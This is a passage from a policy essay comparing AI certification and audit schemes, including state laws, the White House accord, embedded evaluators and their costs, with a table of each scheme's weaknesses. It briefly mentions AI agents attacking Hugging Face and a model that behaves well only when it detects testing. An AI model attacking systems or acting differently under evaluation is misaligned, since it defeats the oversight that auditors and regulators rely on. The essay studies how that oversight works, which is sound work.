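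Developers get a limited legal benefit in return. If someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by the model, the developer can show the court its verification, but only for the specific risks that the verification covered. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. The verification is less valuable to a developer that plans to cheat, because a developer that lies to the verifier loses the benefit if the lie is discovered.

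The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. If the five organisations verified 100 models in total and 1% of those caused serious harm each year, the evaluators would expect to see about one case at most. They could report how many developers took part and whether models met their targets, but probably not whether verified models are safer than others.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

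Of these states, only Illinois has made outside audits compulsory. Its law, signed in July 2026, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. According to the California committee's analysis, the lead auditor must sign a report that lists any significant departures from the law's requirements, assesses the developer's internal controls, describes the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and names the people who did the work.

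Naming the people and methods makes a template report riskier to sign, and the auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the work. Because the audit is compulsory, an unsafe developer can't opt out. But the developer hires the auditor and writes the framework. A developer that promises little can more easily show that it kept its promises, much as a provider in Paul and Nandy's scheme can lower its own pass mark by claiming less. Buyers see only a high-level summary, while the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report.

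### Frontier developers and the assessors they invite in

On 29 September 2026, the White House published an accord in which large AI companies commit to monitoring risks, setting up internal controls and having outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess them, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and an assessor could review controls it had helped design.

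Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from tighter rules on who may assess. The objection is still sound, because a buyer who learns only that a developer has had an independent assessment is like a shopper who doesn't know whether a label is strict or lax.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes to remedy this ambiguity by grading audits on four levels, according to how much assurance they provide. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The grade therefore describes how thorough the audit was rather than how well the developer did. The certificates would also expire, so that nobody relied on an audit of a model that had since changed.

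Under the accord, developers could make the same announcement whether their systems passed a light audit or a deep one. Knowing the audit level could make a large difference. Suppose 60% of systems are safe, and a safe system is twice as likely as an unsafe one to pass a light audit but ten times as likely to pass a deep one. A system that passes the light audit then has a 75% chance of being safe, compared with 94% for one that passes the deep audit.

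Some developers have given outsiders much deeper access than the accord demands. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

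Paperwork that is easy to produce matters little when an assessor can question staff and look at internal records. A developer would have to keep a false story consistent across many people and systems, which is much harder than inventing a report. But the developer chose these assessors and could decline to renew the arrangement. Readers also can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

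According to the California committee, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation would have evaluators say publicly whether a developer's redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. It also calls for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

Embedded assessors produce reports rather than certificates. An insurer's engineer can learn a lot from such a report, but a small business can't easily use it to choose between two products, especially if the companies selling them build on someone else's model.

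### What one deep investigation cost

Few developers get this kind of scrutiny because it is expensive. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for running a model. That figure excludes staff costs and is more than forty times the highest official estimate of the cost of assessing one system under the AI Act.

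An investigation after an attack is bound to cost more than a routine check, and computing will probably become cheaper. But agents also leave longer records as they do more work, and someone or something has to read them. Compliance automation has reduced the cost of claiming that a system is safe much faster than the cost of finding out whether it is. If a certifier charging €7,500 claims to have examined an agent's behaviour in depth, a buyer should ask how it did so.

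OpenAI supplied the credits for free. METR might well have reached the same conclusions if someone else had paid, but an evaluator that can't afford its own computing depends on the goodwill of the company it investigates. The model METR used also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so the two may have shared some errors, which is the problem Bauer identifies. Credits from a neutral fund that could be spent on several companies' models would help with both problems.

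### Which schemes cheap paperwork threatens most

The table lists the schemes roughly from most to least exposed. Several have hardly begun, so the last column is a judgement based on their rules.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who chooses and pays the certifier | What the certifier checks, and how often | What ends the attestation | Exposure to cheap paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's scored questionnaire | A company's own account of its controls | The company applies, and a language model scores the answers | The text of the answers, at each submission | A year without an update | Very high |
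| EU AI Act, self-assessment | A high-risk system | The provider assesses itself | The provider's own tests and documents, and again after a substantial change | A regulator's intervention | High |
| White House accord | A developer's risk controls | The developer | Whatever the developer and assessor agree | No certificate to lose | High with a lenient assessor |
| California's SB 813 | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer, at market rates | The verifier's own approved methods, at no fixed interval | The state can end the verifier's status, but sets no expiry date for audits | Medium to high, depending on the agency's criteria |
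| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures | The applicant | Policies, interviews and sampled records, every year | Serious uncorrected faults, or three years | Medium |
| Illinois audit | A frontier developer's compliance with the law and its own framework | The developer | Controls and internal records, every year | No certificate to lose | Medium |
| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Some biometric systems and regulated products | The provider | Documents and, where necessary, the system | A substantial change, withdrawal, or four to five years | Medium |
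| Connecticut pilot | Specified risks of an AI model | The developer picks from up to five verifiers | Measurable targets, on a continuing basis | Suspension after a material change, or revocation | Low if the targets measure the model's behaviour |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | An AI agent and the company's controls | The applicant | Attacks on the agent every quarter, and controls over a period | A failed retest, or a year | Low for the agent, medium for the controls |
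| Embedded assessors | A developer's models and practices | The developer | Internal systems and staff, within an agreed scope | The end of the agreement | Low |

None of these schemes follows Gujarat's reform in having a neutral body assign the certifier. They have made more progress on retesting, which developers have less reason to resist because they still control who does the testing.

A scheme can be unreliable even if it relies little on paperwork that automated tools can easily produce. AIUC-1's tests could miss a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, and embedded assessors could overlook a danger that nobody thought to look for.

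### Signs of proliferation

New schemes are appearing quickly. Within a year, Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on independent AI audits or verification. Virginia told a commission to study how to license verifiers, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. TechNet, an industry association, cites a similar proposal in Ohio. Two US representatives released a draft bill that would have a federal centre license verifiers and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year.

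These are mostly frameworks for approving certifiers, though, and few certificates exist under them. California's agency has not yet set its criteria and Connecticut's pilot has not begun, so neither state has approved verifiers whose strictness buyers could compare. The risk is greatest once these schemes start. Even under Connecticut's limit of five verifiers, five organisations with their own definitions of acceptable risk could produce five different labels.

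Both states have tried to avoid duplicate work. California's agency must, where practicable, let developers reuse audits that satisfy its requirements, and Connecticut's evaluators must recommend ways for states to recognise one another's verifications. Reuse and mutual recognition would save developers money, but could also let them choose the easiest verification and use it everywhere.

Failure and withdrawal rates would show whether certifiers were turning anyone away, but AI schemes publish little that compares with Energy Star's list of disqualified products. California's verifiers will have to report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding, but the law doesn't require them to say how many developers failed. Connecticut's verifiers will report to the attorney general, who decides what the reports contain. The federal draft does better, because the centre would receive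 the audit results and publish periodic summaries of the findings. Verifiers could report the number of applications, passes, failures and withdrawals with almost no extra work.

### The case for certification and its critics

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's bill, argues that governments lack the technical expertise to oversee AI directly. Under its model, the state sets the safety goals and competing expert organisations work out how to measure them. Developers volunteer because they receive a "trusted seal of approval" and support in court. The Alliance for Secure AI argues that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect.

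If the government lacks the expertise to test AI systems, that is a good reason to let experts write the tests, but a weaker reason to let them compete for the developers they test, since a verifier can win business with an easier method as well as a better one. The argument for competition works only if the government notices when a verifier's methods are too easy, which takes some of the expertise it is supposed to lack. It could manage with less if it sometimes tested the verifiers with a model known to be faulty.

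The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that audit large companies. These firms stake their reputations on every audit they sign, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The threat of such a collapse is real for a large firm with many clients, but weaker for a small audit practice that could close and reopen under another name. Andersen also collapsed only after investors had lost their money, and an energy company's books are easier to reconstruct than a model's behaviour.

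Industry groups worry about fragmentation. The Business Software Alliance opposed both of California's bills because national and international standards were still developing, and TechNet warned that developers working across state lines could face incompatible best practices. Supporters can answer that waiting for a national standard leaves buyers with today's mix of self-declarations and private certificates, and that California's agency must align its criteria with existing standards where possible. The objection is stronger with respect to buyers, because they would have to learn what each state's approval meant.

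In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". The state committee took this as an argument for legislation, because nobody had defined who could audit, by what standards, or how to keep auditors independent and accountable. The committee may be partly right, since people are more likely to train for a profession that the law recognises. But a register doesn't create experts, and if demand for audits rises faster than the number of people able to do them, auditors will probably face the overload that makes certifiers less accurate.

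In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology writes that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring other kinds of expertise. It adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Even an honest, well-paid and independent verifier could therefore certify something that has little to do with safety. Certifiers can partly address this by making narrower claims, such as that a named version withstood a named set of attacks.

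Businesses and safety advocates disagree about how much legal protection a certificate should give its holder. CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, complains in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that an earlier version of the pilot offered no true safe harbour, meaning protection from liability. Without one, few developers may take part, and buyers would then learn almost nothing from seeing that a developer is unverified. But full protection would appeal most to developers with unsafe systems, since they have the most liability to escape. Connecticut's compromise, which lets developers show the certificate to a court but not rely on it as a complete defence, therefore seems sensible.

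Others think voluntary schemes are too weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that qualified third parties should have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed. California's legislators have been reluctant to require even audits. Early versions of two laws the state passed in 2025, one for frontier developers and one for companion chatbots, included compulsory audits, but legislators removed the requirement from both before passing them.

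Compulsory testing would stop unsafe developers from opting out, and a government that can block a release has more power than a certifier that can only withhold a seal. It would also make every mistake in the test more serious. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wasn't obvious which standards would work, and that the way to find out was to build a trial system and gather evidence. Connecticut's pilot could supply some of that evidence if its verifiers record how many models they reject and let someone else retest the ones they pass.
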